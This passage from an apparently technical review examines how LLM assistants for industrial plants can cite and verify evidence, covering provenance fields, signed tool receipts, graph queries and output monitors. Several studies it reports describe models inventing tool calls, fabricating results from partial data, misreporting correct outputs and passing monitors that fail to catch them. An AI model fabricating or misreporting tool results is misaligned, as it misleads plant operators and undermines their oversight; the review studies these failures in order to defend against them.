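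The same answer calls L14HT a "high-temperature condition", which is also doubtful because the engineers in the thread use the very similar name L14HS for the speed relay. L14HT is condition C in the trip rule, so an engineer who trusted the explanation might look for overheating that never occurred.

Neither error affects the graph. The model had all the right connections but seems to have lacked the meanings of the signal names. The remedy that worked for AgentAM's invented training range might also work here. If the plant keeps a description of each signal, the software can return it with the name so that the model doesn't have to guess the meaning.

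### What could cause a trip and what did

Control logic shows which conditions can trip a turbine, but not which of them occurred on a particular night. Fu and Gabriel use their graph to identify the possible causes, and recorded measurements and an engineer's judgement to establish the actual one.

Fu and Gabriel illustrate this with a real bleed-valve trip from October 2025, which they replayed afterwards. The graph led from L86CBPS_F_A to the rule in RUNG_29 and its position-deviation input. A separate trip-analysis function then checked the historian and found that the commanded position had fallen from 100 to 40 while the measured position had stayed near 97. The deviation was therefore real as far as the instruments could show, and Fu and Gabriel conclude that the valve had not moved.

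The historian is especially important because the rule includes a latch. After a trip, D can hold the signal on even if the valve has since reached its commanded position, so the current state of the logic may not show what started the trip. But a stuck position sensor would also have kept reading 97, and someone would have to inspect the valve to rule that out.

An assistant can use the logic graph to support the statement "a position deviation can cause this trip", but it must read the measurements before it can support the claim "the valve stuck". An answer that includes both should cite the logic revision for the first and the historian query for the second.

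This was a single replay of a past event. Site policies keep usage data inside the plants, so Fu and Gabriel have no figures on whether the assistant helps engineers find causes faster or more accurately.

### When plant records disagree

Fu and Gabriel largely avoid conflicts between documents by taking all of the logic from one export. Other questions have no such single source. *Safety System Complexity* (Parham, 2026) describes a system that links P&IDs, equipment registers, hazard analyses, records of plant changes and incident reports. Language models extract the evidence, guided by a structured vocabulary of process safety. The system flags discrepancies between the sources and gives operators answers they can trace to the evidence.

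This is a promising use of language models because people rarely have time to compare thousands of records by hand, but the public evidence is thin. Parham's account is a one-page conference abstract without figures or examples, so it does not show how many of the discrepancies were real or how operators saw them. It also comes from a vendor, since Parham's company sells a risk platform called HazNav, according to Creative Destruction Lab's *uc2c.ai*.

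What should an operator see when records conflict? Suppose someone asks for the set pressure of the relief valve on V-101. A useful answer to this invented question might read:

> The change record for the modification installed in March 2024 lists 8 bar gauge, but the P&ID (revision C, 2019) and the equipment register (last updated 2021) both list 10 bar gauge. Under the site's rule, an installed change overrides older records, so 8 bar gauge applies. The P&ID and the register need correcting.

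The site's engineers should decide in advance which source takes precedence, and ordinary software, rather than the language model, should apply that rule. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that 13 models ranked kinds of sources in a consistent order of credibility, but that repeating a claim from less credible sources could reverse the preference. In the example, the outdated value appears twice, so a model might choose it over the current one.

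Choosing the newest record is not safe either. *ConflictRAG* (2026) handles conflicts between older and newer sources by preferring the latest one and mentioning the change. That would work here, but if the plant had approved the new valve and not yet installed it, the newest record would describe the wrong valve.

If the rule cannot settle the question, perhaps because the change record has no installation date, the assistant should show both values without choosing between them and ask someone to check the valve. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company assistants, scores conflicts in a similar way. In one example, a memo and a later notice give different dates for an event. An answer that gives only the memo's date fails, and one that reports both dates passes.

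### Finding out that a revision is out of date

Two revisions of a procedure may differ in a single number, so a search by similarity tends to return both. Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues (2025), in *VersionRAG*, measured this effect using software documentation. One model answered 40.5% of questions correctly with ordinary retrieval, and 85.5% when software first restricted the search to the right document and version. A plant could apply this simple filter to its manuals and procedures, but it would need a reliable register of which revision is in force.

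*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025), which describes an assistant for a particle detector at CERN, shows what such a register might involve. Experts give each document a validity period and remove superseded procedures or mark them obsolete. The operator sees the identifier, version and timestamp of each passage along with the answer.

Gaps in the register are a serious problem. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four language models to check answers that cited internet standards, including 48 that cited a standard since replaced by a newer one. With a correct register, each model caught at least 47 of the 48. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the register, so that it listed those old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 affected answers each model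 caught.

| Model | Both documents, no register | With the incomplete register | With a warning that the register is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The models were given both documents each time, and most had been able to spot the replacement without help. When given the incomplete register, they mostly accepted the outdated citation without comment. Changing the entry to "no replacement recorded", which was true, helped little. The warning helped three of the four models a great deal, but they also resumed flagging some standards that were still in force.

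This result comes from internet standards and may not hold for plant documents, but it suggests separating the register lookup from the document comparison. Ordinary software can look up the revision in the register and catch every replacement listed there. A language model can compare the documents without seeing the register and flag possible replacements missing from it. A person would have to review these flags, since models working from the documents alone wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of 48 valid older standards. The operator should see "no newer revision in the register, last updated 3 March" rather than "current".

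None of these checks helps when all the records contain the same error. AIChE's *Ensure drawings and procedures are accurate* (2022) describes a plant where two hazard analyses had relied on an automatic cut-off to prevent a tank from overfilling. Both the drawings and the operating procedures omitted an emergency power supply. The cut-off failed to stop a transfer, apparently because the pump was running on that supply, and the tank overfilled and released oleum, a highly corrosive form of sulphuric acid. Software that compared the drawings with the procedures would not have detected the omission, so someone had to inspect the wiring to find it.

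## Maintenance assistants that must cite the records they used

An engineer who wants to know why a pump keeps failing has to combine sensor readings, old work orders and tables of known failure modes, whereas the turbine assistant could take all its logic from one authoritative export. Three systems from 2026 use a language model for this kind of work. In IndustryAssetEQA, the model must cite its source in a form that software can check. The Condition Insight Agent gives the model only evidence that ordinary code has prepared. In a study based on a graph database, the model writes a query instead of reading the records itself, and when the database lacks the answer, the model can add it.

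### A provenance field that the model fills in

*IndustryAssetEQA* (Shyalika, Patel and Sheth, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about *episodes*, each covering one machine over a fixed period, such as the 24 hours before a failure. Ordinary code reduces the episode's sensor readings to features, such as the mean vibration or the trend in pressure, and stores them under an identifier with the names of the source files and the row number.

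For each question, software puts the episode's identifier and main features into the prompt, with any relevant entries from a graph of 63 failure modes. The model must reply with four fields: a direct answer, its reasoning, the provenance and a confidence. The provenance field names the episode and the features behind the answer. For example, an answer about one machine's average vibration would cite the episode pdm_m56_comp3_2015-01-02T03 and the feature vibration_mean.

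A *verifier* made of fixed code then looks up the episode and checks that the identifier exists, that the episode has the named features, and that the file and row match if the model gave them. A safety gate flags answers that fail and sends problem cases to a person.

For what-if questions, the system also has a simple risk model. From an episode's features *x*, it estimates the probability that the machine is healthy, and defines the risk as

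*r* = 1 − P(healthy | *x*)

To estimate the effect of maintenance, the software changes the relevant feature and recalculates the risk. In the paper's example, resetting the hours since a component's last maintenance from 477 to 0 cuts the risk of failure from 1.000 to 0.000. One service seems very unlikely to reduce the risk that much, and Shyalika and colleagues call these results surrogate estimates, not proven causal effects, so an answer could cite this result accurately and still be badly wrong. The software nevertheless gives the estimate a confidence of 100%, because its formula measures only how far the starting risk is from 50%.

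### From the model alone to the full system

Shyalika and colleagues tested the design on 13,241 episodes from four datasets, covering rotating machinery, turbofan engines, a small production line and a hydraulic test rig. Each row of the table adds something to the row above. The first figure in each cell is for GPT-4o-mini and the second is for Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since overtaken both.

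| System | Valid format | Valid citation | Diagnosis matches | Direction of risk matches | Explanation sentences with support | Claims verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 42 / 39% | 47 / 44% | 62 / 59% | 45 / 44% | 8 / 10% | 12 / 12% |
| With episode data | 52 / 54% | 62 / 65% | 71 / 73% | 45 / 44% | 23 / 27% | 25 / 28% |
| With the failure-mode graph | 52 / 55% | 62 / 62% | 73 / 73% | 45 / 44% | 56 / 58% | 51 / 54% |
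| With required provenance | 82 / 80% | 83 / 84% | 89 / 87% | 45 / 44% | 63 / 61% | 59 / 60% |
| Full system, with the risk model | 88 / 90% | 89 / 89% | 94 / 95% | 88 / 91% | 72 / 78% | 67 / 74% |

The episode data and the failure-mode graph improved the explanations most. Requiring provenance improved format and citations most, but part of that gain is automatic because the two preceding systems did not have to return a fixed format or name their sources.

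The last two answer scores also need caution. The direction of risk counts as right when it matches the risk model, which the language model can access only in the full system. The rise to about 90% therefore shows that the language model reports the risk model's result, but it is little evidence of whether maintenance would have that effect. The diagnosis score may be too high because the sample questions are about *why* an episode has a certain label, so they already contain the label.

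A blind review is probably better evidence, although its sample is small. Ten experts assessed 22 questions and answers and found severe overclaims in 2% of the full system's answers, compared with 28% for the model alone.

### What a valid citation proves

A filled-in provenance field does not prove that the model used the record. The prompt already contains the episode's identifier and the names of its features, so the model can copy them into the field and write the explanation from memory. The verifier would accept the result, although the citation would be unfaithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense.

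The scores suggest that this matters in practice. In the full system, 89% of answers had a valid citation, but only 72% to 78% of the explanation sentences had support in the evidence. Some answers with valid citations almost certainly contained unsupported claims. (A small language model judged the support, and it may have rejected some fair paraphrases.)

One of the paper's examples shows how a citation can be valid but irrelevant. The example, a reference answer that code assembled without a language model, explains a rotor or bearing vibration fault on machine 56 by citing the mean, spread and minimum of the voltage, although its failure profile lists vibration as the associated sensor. All three voltage features exist in the episode, so the verifier would accept them from a model. Two other examples describe the same episode's fault as a restriction that raises the discharge pressure,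 and the verifier would accept the voltage citation whichever diagnosis was right.

It would be safer for software to write the episode's identifier into the answer, since software chose the episode. The field would then reliably show which record the model had received. To find out whether the model uses the values, a plant could change a value in a test record and see whether the answer changes. In a cruder test, Shyalika and colleagues removed the episode store, and the share of supported sentences fell from 72% to 27%. This suggests that the model generally relies on the records, but it cannot show that the model did so for a particular answer.

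### Evidence that fixed code prepares

*Evidence-Driven Reasoning for Industrial Maintenance Using Heterogeneous Data* (O'Donncha, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the Condition Insight Agent, which summarises a machine's condition and recommends maintenance. The agent runs inside enterprise maintenance software, and IBM sells what appears to be the same system under the name Maximo Condition Insight.

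Before the model sees anything, fixed code turns the plant's records into an evidence packet, and the prompt tells the model to use nothing else. Work orders become counts and recurring symptoms. Meter readings become descriptions of behaviour, which depend on the type of meter. For a running-hours meter, the code calculates the increase between readings, so a negative increase means a reset and a long flat stretch means inactivity. For a gauge such as a thermometer, it calculates how unusual each reading *v* is, using the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of all the readings:

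*z* = (*v* − *m*) / *s*

If *z* is far enough from zero, the code flags an anomaly.

Fixed code gives repeatable results, but it can leave out something important. With *N* readings, *z* can never exceed (*N* − 1)/√*N*, which is 2.85 for ten readings. If an engineer set the threshold at 3, a common choice, this test could not flag any of the ten, however extreme. The code also looks for abrupt changes between readings, which may well catch an extreme reading. But if both tests missed it, the packet would not report the anomaly, and a summary that accurately reflected the packet would omit it too.

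The code also links work orders to known failure modes by comparing the meaning of their descriptions. It uses unbalanced optimal transport, which can leave a work order unmatched. The same texts always produce the same links, but a link can be wrong.

### Rules for the overall condition

The model assigns each machine to one of three categories: normal, needs attention or not enough data. Separate code applies explicit rules to the same evidence, such as open or delayed work orders, emergency repairs, alerts and meter anomalies. The system then compares the two results.

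O'Donncha and colleagues report that the system revises or suppresses unsupported conclusions, but the only check they describe in detail concerns the rating given to equipment, such as "normal". The explanations and recommendations seem to depend mainly on the prompt. The check could therefore catch a "normal" rating for a pump with a delayed emergency repair, but probably not a wrong explanation of why the pump overheats.

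They tested the packet and the prompt separately:

| Input and prompt | Unsupported statements | Specific statements | Category agrees with the rules | Insights per machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records, simple prompt | 21.4% | 20% | 68% | 5.0 |
| Evidence packet, simple prompt | 0.3% | 66% | 70% | 4.9 |
| Evidence packet, prompt with the rules | 0.8% | 71% | 91% | 3.3 |

The packet almost eliminated unsupported statements but barely changed how often the model chose the right category. Putting the rules in the prompt made the model choose correctly more often, though its category still differed from the code's 9% of the time. Since the code already computes the category, a plant could display that result and ask the model to explain it.

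The 21.4% may exaggerate how badly the model did with raw records. A second language model judged the statements, and a statement was defined as unsupported if nothing in the structured evidence backed it. A true statement about a raw reading that the packet omits could therefore be counted as unsupported.

The deployment covered about 1,500 machines and other assets at 14 sites. The system classed a substantial portion of them as "not enough data", which is encouraging, because filling those gaps with plausible text would be much more dangerous. Staff estimated that reviewing one asset by hand takes 20 to 30 minutes. The system produces a summary in 15 to 30 seconds, though a person still has to check it. Staff who overrode the system mostly did so because of local knowledge or planned changes.

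O'Donncha and colleagues do not report how often staff overrode the system, or whether the flagged machines went on to fail. The deployment shows that the system is practical at this scale, but not how often its conclusions are right. So far its recommendations have only been advisory. IBM says its AI will soon be able to create or update work orders automatically. A wrong explanation would then do more harm, especially if nobody reads it before a crew sets out.

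### Answers from a graph query

*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* tested another way to keep a language model close to the records. The researchers took 139 questions from AssetOpsBench and loaded the benchmark's data into a graph database, where links connect chillers to their sensors and events. They then compared three ways of answering:

| Method | Questions passed |
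|---|---|
| GPT-4 searches and interprets documents through tools | 65% |
| A model writes a graph query, the database runs it and the model phrases the result | 82–83% |
| Hand-written operations, with no language model | 99% |

A query makes a good provenance record because anyone can read it and run it again, but it can still fail to match the question. For example, the study pairs a question about how many events one chiller had in 2019 with a query that has no condition on the year. The omission is probably just an abbreviation, but a database that ran the query would return a real count for the wrong period, similar to how the Greek assistant sometimes retrieved data from the wrong day.

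The graph probably explains only part of the jump from 65% to 82%. With a naive prompt, the query method passed only 55% of the questions, fewer than the method without a graph. It improved after the researchers added example queries and described the data properly. They also scored the answers with the benchmark's own rubric, on which gpt-4.1 completed 71% of the tasks with the graph, compared with a published 65% without it. That comparison is imperfect because different language models did the judging.

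The researchers describe the 99% as a ceiling for questions that the graph can answer. They wrote the operations for this benchmark, and only 86 of the 139 answers came from a graph query. The other 53 came from knowledge that the programmers had put into the code, so an operator could not trace them to a plant record. Such operations are still a good choice for routine questions, and these took 63 milliseconds on average.

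### Facts that the model adds to the graph

When a question concerns equipment that the graph does not contain, the study uses *generation-augmented knowledge*. If a lookup finds nothing, a language model writes the missing facts as database commands. The database stores them as new nodes, each tagged "LLM-derived", and then answers the question from them. Later questions can use the stored nodes, so the model does not have to generate them again.

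The researchers tried this on 88 questions about ten types of equipment that were missing from the graph, such as electric motors and steam turbines. The model created 201 nodes, including 106 failure modes and the sensors that would detect them. A language-model judge passed 72 of the 88 answers (82%), but only five of nine for electric motors. The researchers attribute the weak results to missing failure modes rather than invented ones. An omission can be just as serious in a plant, because an engineer may assume the list is complete.

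The stored nodes create a risk that the earlier assistants did not have. AgentAM's invented training range did no harm beyond the conversation unless someone copied it, whereas an invented node stays in the database. Here is an invented example of how it could turn into apparent plant data:

1. In March, an engineer asks how to detect bearing wear in an electric motor. The graph has no electric motors, so the model creates nodes for the motor, the failure mode and a vibration sensor. All three carry the tag.
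2. In June, a technician asks which failures the sensors on the plant's electric motors can detect. The model writes an ordinary query that requests only the names of the sensors and failure modes.
3. The database returns "vibration sensor" and "bearing wear". The tag is still in the database, but the query did not ask for it.
4. The assistant replies that, according to the plant's graph, a vibration sensor monitors the motors for bearing wear. Nobody ever installed one.
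5. The technician postpones a manual inspection and gives the sensor as the reason in a work order. The next data import loads that work order as a genuine plant record, without a tag.

Someone checking the trace in June would find a real query and an accurately reported result. The study does not report a case like this, but the first three steps are quite possible under its design, which deliberately allows ordinary queries to retrieve generated facts for later questions.

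The tag keeps generated facts distinguishable from imported ones inside the database. An auditor can list or delete the generated facts, and a query can exclude them. *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* argues that this keeps the method from being "a way to launder model output as data". That is true only as long as the tag stays with the fact. The tag can disappear when a query returns only names, much as provenance can disappear when one agent passes a result to another. The paper also mentions tags only on nodes, although the false claim in its example is in the link between the motors and a sensor.

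A plant using this method could exclude tagged nodes from ordinary queries by default. If an engineer chose to include them, the database should return the tag with every value, and software, rather than the model, should print "generated by a language model, not plant data" next to the answer.

### Validation before a generated fact becomes data

According to *Samyama* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026), which describes the software behind the graph, the database's safeguards check that new entries fit its structure, reject destructive commands and limit the rate of changes. They do not check whether a generated fact is true, so "Electric motors have a vibration sensor" would pass all three even if it were false. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru acknowledge that generated facts may be wrong, and leave a comparison with hand-checked reference graphs to future work.

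A model can also add facts to a database before anyone asks a question. *Agentic Enrichment*, part of Samyama's documentation, describes how adding a node can trigger a model to search the web and add related facts. The database logs these changes, but the documentation marks the log as an Enterprise feature. A plant would need that log, or one of its own, to know when a generated fact was added.

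The graph study also leaves the most important step to future work, which is to validate generated nodes against an authority before anyone trusts them as data. It suggests ISO 14224, an international standard for reliability and maintenance data in oil and gas. Such checks can be automated, but the results are not yet convincing. Shyalika and colleagues compared the 1,004 relationships in their failure-mode graph with ISO-style specifications and judged 96% valid, but they report only about 77% support for the best-supported kind of relationship and under 10% for the weakest.

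A standard could at best confirm that bearing wear is a recognised failure of electric motors. Someone would have to check the equipment register or look at the motor itself to confirm that a particular motor has a vibration sensor.

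## Signed tool receipts and automatic checks of answers

In IndustryAssetEQA, the model fills in the provenance field itself, so it can copy a valid identifier from its prompt without using the record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) instead assigns the recording of provenance to the software that executes the tool calls. For each call, the software creates a signed record, called a *tool receipt*, and can check the model's claims against it. Basu designed receipts for personal assistants that read email and calendars, but the software that runs a plant's tools could create them in the same way.

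### What a receipt contains

Suppose an operator asks how many alarms are active on V-101, and the alarm system returns three. The receipt would have these fields (the entries are invented):

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | R-17 | Lets an answer cite this call |
| Tool name | Alarm search | Records which tool ran |
| Input hash | Code calculated from the arguments | Reveals a later change to the arguments |
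| Output hash | Code calculated from the raw output | Reveals a later change to the output |
| Result count | 3 | Checks stated counts, and claims that nothing was found |
| Extracted facts | High temperature, low level, pump vibration | Checks stated names and values |
| Time and duration | 02:14:05; 0.15 seconds | Dates the call |
| Signature | Code calculated from other fields and a secret key | Reveals a forged receipt |

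A *hash* is a short code calculated from data. If the data changes, the code will almost certainly no longer match, but nobody can read the data from the code. A plant would therefore also have to store the arguments and raw output, as the Greek grid assistant does.

Fixed code for each tool extracts the facts for the receipt. The programmers who write this code have to decide in advance which facts matter. If they leave out a reading's status, the receipt cannot be used to check that status.

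The signature is

HMAC-SHA256(identifier | tool name | input hash | output hash | time, secret key)

HMAC is a standard way to sign a message with a secret key. The language model never receives the key, so it cannot produce a valid receipt for a call that did not happen. Basu writes that a change to the result count would invalidate the signature, but the formula as printed does not include the count or the extracted facts, so someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without detection. A plant should sign every field. Failing that, it could recount the alarms in the stored output, because the signature covers that output's hash.

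### Five alarms claimed, three recorded

The model receives the raw output and the receipt's identifier. It must label each factual claim as direct tool output, an inference, a comparison, an outside source, an absence of results or a statement without evidence. (Basu adapted these categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy.)

Suppose the model now writes "V-101 has five active alarms", labels this as direct tool output and cites R-17. The checking software looks up R-17, confirms the signature and compares the two counts. Because the receipt records three alarms, not five, the software warns the operator or blocks the answer, depending on the plant's configuration. It would also catch "no active alarms", because the count in the receipt is not zero.

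If the model wrote "the alarms are probably harmless" and labelled this as an inference, the software would check only that the alarms exist. The operator would see that the judgement came from the model, but nothing would have tested it.

Because the software creates exactly one receipt per call, the receipts form a complete record of the calls. If the assistant invents a call, its citation will have no matching receipt. In the Korean air-handling plant, none of GLM-5.2's five false setpoint changes would have had one. The record also shows calls that the answer leaves out. If V-101 had two transmitters, and the assistant read 0.2 bar from one and 1.8 bar from the other but cited only the lower reading, the receipt for the higher one would remain unused. Many unused receipts will be harmless, since assistants often look up things that turn out to be irrelevant, but listing them below the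 answer would add little burden.

### How the checks performed

Basu tested the checks on 1,800 scenarios in four languages. Of these, 1,200 contained an inserted error, 200 of each of six types. The checks detected 94.2% of invented tool calls, 91.3% of false claims that nothing was found, 89.1% of altered facts and 87.6% of wrong counts. The detection rates were lowest for inferences presented as facts (82.3%) and invented web sources (78.4%). The checks wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer.

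The paper's overall detection rate of 91% is hard to reconcile with these figures, which average 87%. The software also missed almost 6% of the invented calls, which is odd because looking up a nonexistent identifier should always fail.

Real errors may be harder to catch than Basu's invented calls, which cited identifiers that did not exist. AgentAM's model simply wrote a "spatter index" into its answer. The software can treat a claim without a label as ungrounded, but 8% to 15% of answers, depending on the model, lacked the required labels. Many of those answers were presumably correct, and operators may start to ignore warnings if too many appear on correct answers.

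A valid receipt shows that the software ran a particular tool and received a particular output. It does not show that the output was right. For example, readings from the blocked gauge in Augusta would have had valid receipts. A receipt also does not show that the assistant made enough calls, and all nine of gpt-4.1's calls in the welding study would have had valid receipts.

### Linking calls into a history

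Each receipt describes one call. To follow a value through several steps, such as from a database through a program to a report, software also needs links between the records. W3C PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a vocabulary for them. As Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *PROV-AGENT*, explain, it has three core classes:

- an *entity* is a piece of data, such as the reading of 0.2 bar;
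- an *activity* is a process that uses or produces data, such as the historian query that returned the reading;
- an *agent* is a person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity.

PROV connects entities and activities through standard relationships. The query "used" its arguments, and the reading "was generated by" the query. In PROV's terms, a receipt's tool name and time describe an activity, and its hashes identify entities. A plant could use PROV to record the links and receipts to provide the signature.

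PROV-AGENT extends the vocabulary to language models. It records each model call as an activity, with the prompt, the response and the model's settings, and links the call to the tool that relied on it. Souza and colleagues illustrate this with a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several possible settings for the next layer, and an analysis routine scores them. An assistant based on GPT-4o then chooses a setting. Each choice informs the next, so one bad decision can affect many later layers.

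With the linked records, an engineer can trace a surprising choice for layer 2 back to the prompt, the scores and the sensor data, and forwards to every later decision that depended on it. Forward tracing would be especially useful in a plant, where staff who found a stuck pressure transmitter could list all the answers and work orders that had relied on its readings.

In the printing example, the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, and the queries shown ran on a workflow that imitated the planned one. The paper shows what an engineer can ask but does not measure whether the answers help people find errors faster. The stored response is only the model's explanation of its choice, which may not be the real reason.

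### A passage that reproduces the answer

Receipts and PROV record what a model received. For a long document, the operator also needs to know which part supports the answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a strict test. Suppose a model *L* answers question *Q* from text *T* with answer *A*. A passage *P* from *T* is *verifiable provenance* if

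*L*(*P*, *Q*) is equivalent to *A*

The same model must give the same answer when it sees only the passage. The sources a model names when asked often fail this test. Three models named the sentences behind an answer, but they reproduced the answer from those sentences alone in only about 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model.

Lin and colleagues' software, BLIP, therefore searches for a short passage that reproduces the answer by itself. It divides the text into 20 blocks, ranks them by relevance and looks for a small set of top-ranked blocks that is sufficient. It then deletes sentences from those blocks as long as the answer stays the same. On five sets of documents, the final passage averaged 3% to 11% of the text, and finding it cost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much as answering the original question. That seems affordable for a question about a safety procedure, though the extra 4 to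 10 seconds could be annoying in a control room.

A passage can pass the check by reproducing the answer without supporting it. In one example, the question is when a paper was published, and BLIP finds the right year in a reference to a different paper. If the question is what the average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is, the number 3 alone reproduces the answer. A passage can also reproduce a wrong answer.

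In manuals, a short passage can also leave out a condition that makes the answer safe. Suppose one sentence limits a section to pumps with ceramic seals, and the next gives a maximum temperature of 80 °C. If the model still answers "80 °C" without the first sentence, BLIP deletes that sentence, and the reader can't see that the limit applies only to those pumps. It would be better to highlight the passage on its original page than to show it alone.

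The test can also reveal when an answer did not depend on the document. A model answering from memory may give the same answer with no passage at all. BLIP could then delete every sentence, leaving the operator with an empty result as a warning.

### Invented results when the tool never ran

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested how often 13 models reported a tool's result without running any tool. The tools simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. The rate was 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These rates are lower bounds, because the rule used to count fabrications missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged.

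The rate closely followed the share of runs without a tool call, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The *harness*, the software that passes text between the model and its tools, was a large part of the cause. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs without a tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same response. The harness accepted the answer and stopped without running the tool.

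Programmers can fix a harness without a better model. They can stop the model's output after a tool request, or reject an answer that follows a request the software has not executed. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with Gurram's harness but in 93.5% with the model's native format for tool calls. The models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to current models, but a plant that writes its own harness could still make the same mistake.

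### A monitor compared with random refusal

Gurram also tested a simple monitor that withheld an answer after a second tool or validation error, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned.

At first the monitor seemed to work well. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld 33.5% of answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. But withholding any answers reduces the number of wrong ones. If a fraction *w* of answers is wrong and software withholds a fraction *a* at random, the expected share of wrong answers is

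*w*(1 − *a*) = 55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

Most of the improvement therefore came from answering less often. Even the remaining four points were doubtful, because the original scoring compared answers with descriptions of the tasks instead of correct results. Gurram rescored the runs against recomputed tool outputs. Of the 186 tasks on which the monitor withheld an answer, the unmonitored model had answered 100 wrongly. Refusing the same number of tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall came from normal variation between runs, but the monitor was no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. Its refusals were also no more accurate than random ones on three open-weight models.

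The number check did particularly badly, as only 24% of the answers it withheld were wrong, partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as data. Answers about plants contain many equipment tags, such as V-101 and P-204, which could cause many more false alarms. The Greek assistant's typed facts avoid this problem because the model does not write the numbers.

### The wrong vessel, correctly reported

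Number matching can also pass wrong answers, which is a more serious weakness than false alarms. If the model reads V-102 when the operator asked about V-101, the check passes because the number the model reports appears in the trace.

To test how much damage such a call can do, Gurram changed one argument in the model's first request, for example from London to Manchester. The new value was valid, so the tool ran normally. Across 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where calls in the altered run executed without validation errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. It was rare for a model to notice the error and repeat the call correctly.

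The monitor's error rule did not help detect the problem, because a valid call produces no error. The rule fired in 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the same tasks without the change. A receipt alone would not reveal the problem either, because it would correctly certify that the software had read V-102.

To catch this error, software has to compare the call's arguments with the question. If the operator typed "V-101" and the only pressure reading is tagged V-102, the software can withhold the answer. In Gurram's replay, such a check separated altered runs from normal ones, though partly because of how the test was built. The check would be harder to apply if the operator typed "the vessel we vented earlier", because the software would first have to work out which vessel the operator meant.

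### Tools that return half the data

A valid call to the right source can still return incomplete data. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, studied this with a real file system, small databases and a local web server. They gave four models 30 tasks and introduced nine kinds of fault, which produced 2,100 faulted runs. A judge compared each answer with the known result.

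The share of fabricated answers ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated in 19.0% of runs, although it answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4. "Fabricated" here includes any wrong or unsupported result that the model states as fact, even one calculated from real but incomplete data. The type of fault mattered even more than the model:

| Fault | Fabricated | Failure admitted or no result | Correct |
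|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table and gave no error message. The model added up those rows and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the real total was $48,750.

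To confirm that the content of the tool's output caused the fabrications, Kaynar and colleagues kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Models fabricated in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned an explicit refusal. Clear errors therefore help a lot, but they helped less here than in Sethi and colleagues' study, where signalled failures led to almost no misleading answers.

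Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor, based on a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that could send the agent corrective instructions after an error. Before the agent's answer became final, code searched the tool outputs for the answer's main values and recalculated sums, averages and counts. A language model checked whether the answer still addressed the question. If the answer failed a check, the agent could revise it once.

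The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. This is much better evidence than Gurram's first result because correct answers also increased. However, some of the gain may come from a stronger model's advice, and the monitor averaged 6.4 model calls per run.

It helped least with partial data, where the danger was greatest. Fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and a version that used only code for the final check did not reduce it at all. The wrong revenue total was a correct sum of the rows the model had received, so recalculation confirmed it. An instruction to be honest did not help with partial data either, presumably because the models did not detect that anything was missing. The tool has to report how much data it should have returned, as the completeness check in the Greek assistant does.

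### Errors after a correct call

An assistant can make the right tool call, receive "V-101, 0.2 bar gauge, status uncertain", and still misreport it. *ToolHACE* (Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues, 2026) divides such errors into four classes. The answers in the table are invented, but the share for each class comes from 2,155 faulty answers by small open-weight models.

| Error class | Example answer about V-101 | Share |
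|---|---|---|
| Answer mismatch: contradicts the tool | "2.0 bar gauge, status uncertain" | 14.2% |
| Overgeneration: adds unsupported content | "0.2 bar gauge, status uncertain, as usual after venting" | 29.8% |
| Undergeneration: omits something the user needs | "0.2 bar gauge" | 32.7% |
| Missing tool: refers to an action that no tool can perform | "0.2 bar gauge, status uncertain. Shall I close the inlet valve?" | 23.3% |

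Only the first class is an obvious target for number matching, and it was the least common. Omissions were the most common and are hard to detect because they leave no false phrase to mark. A receipt would help only if the software checked that the answer included every important fact. In the example, the answer cites the right call and gives the right number, but the operator does not learn that the reading is uncertain.

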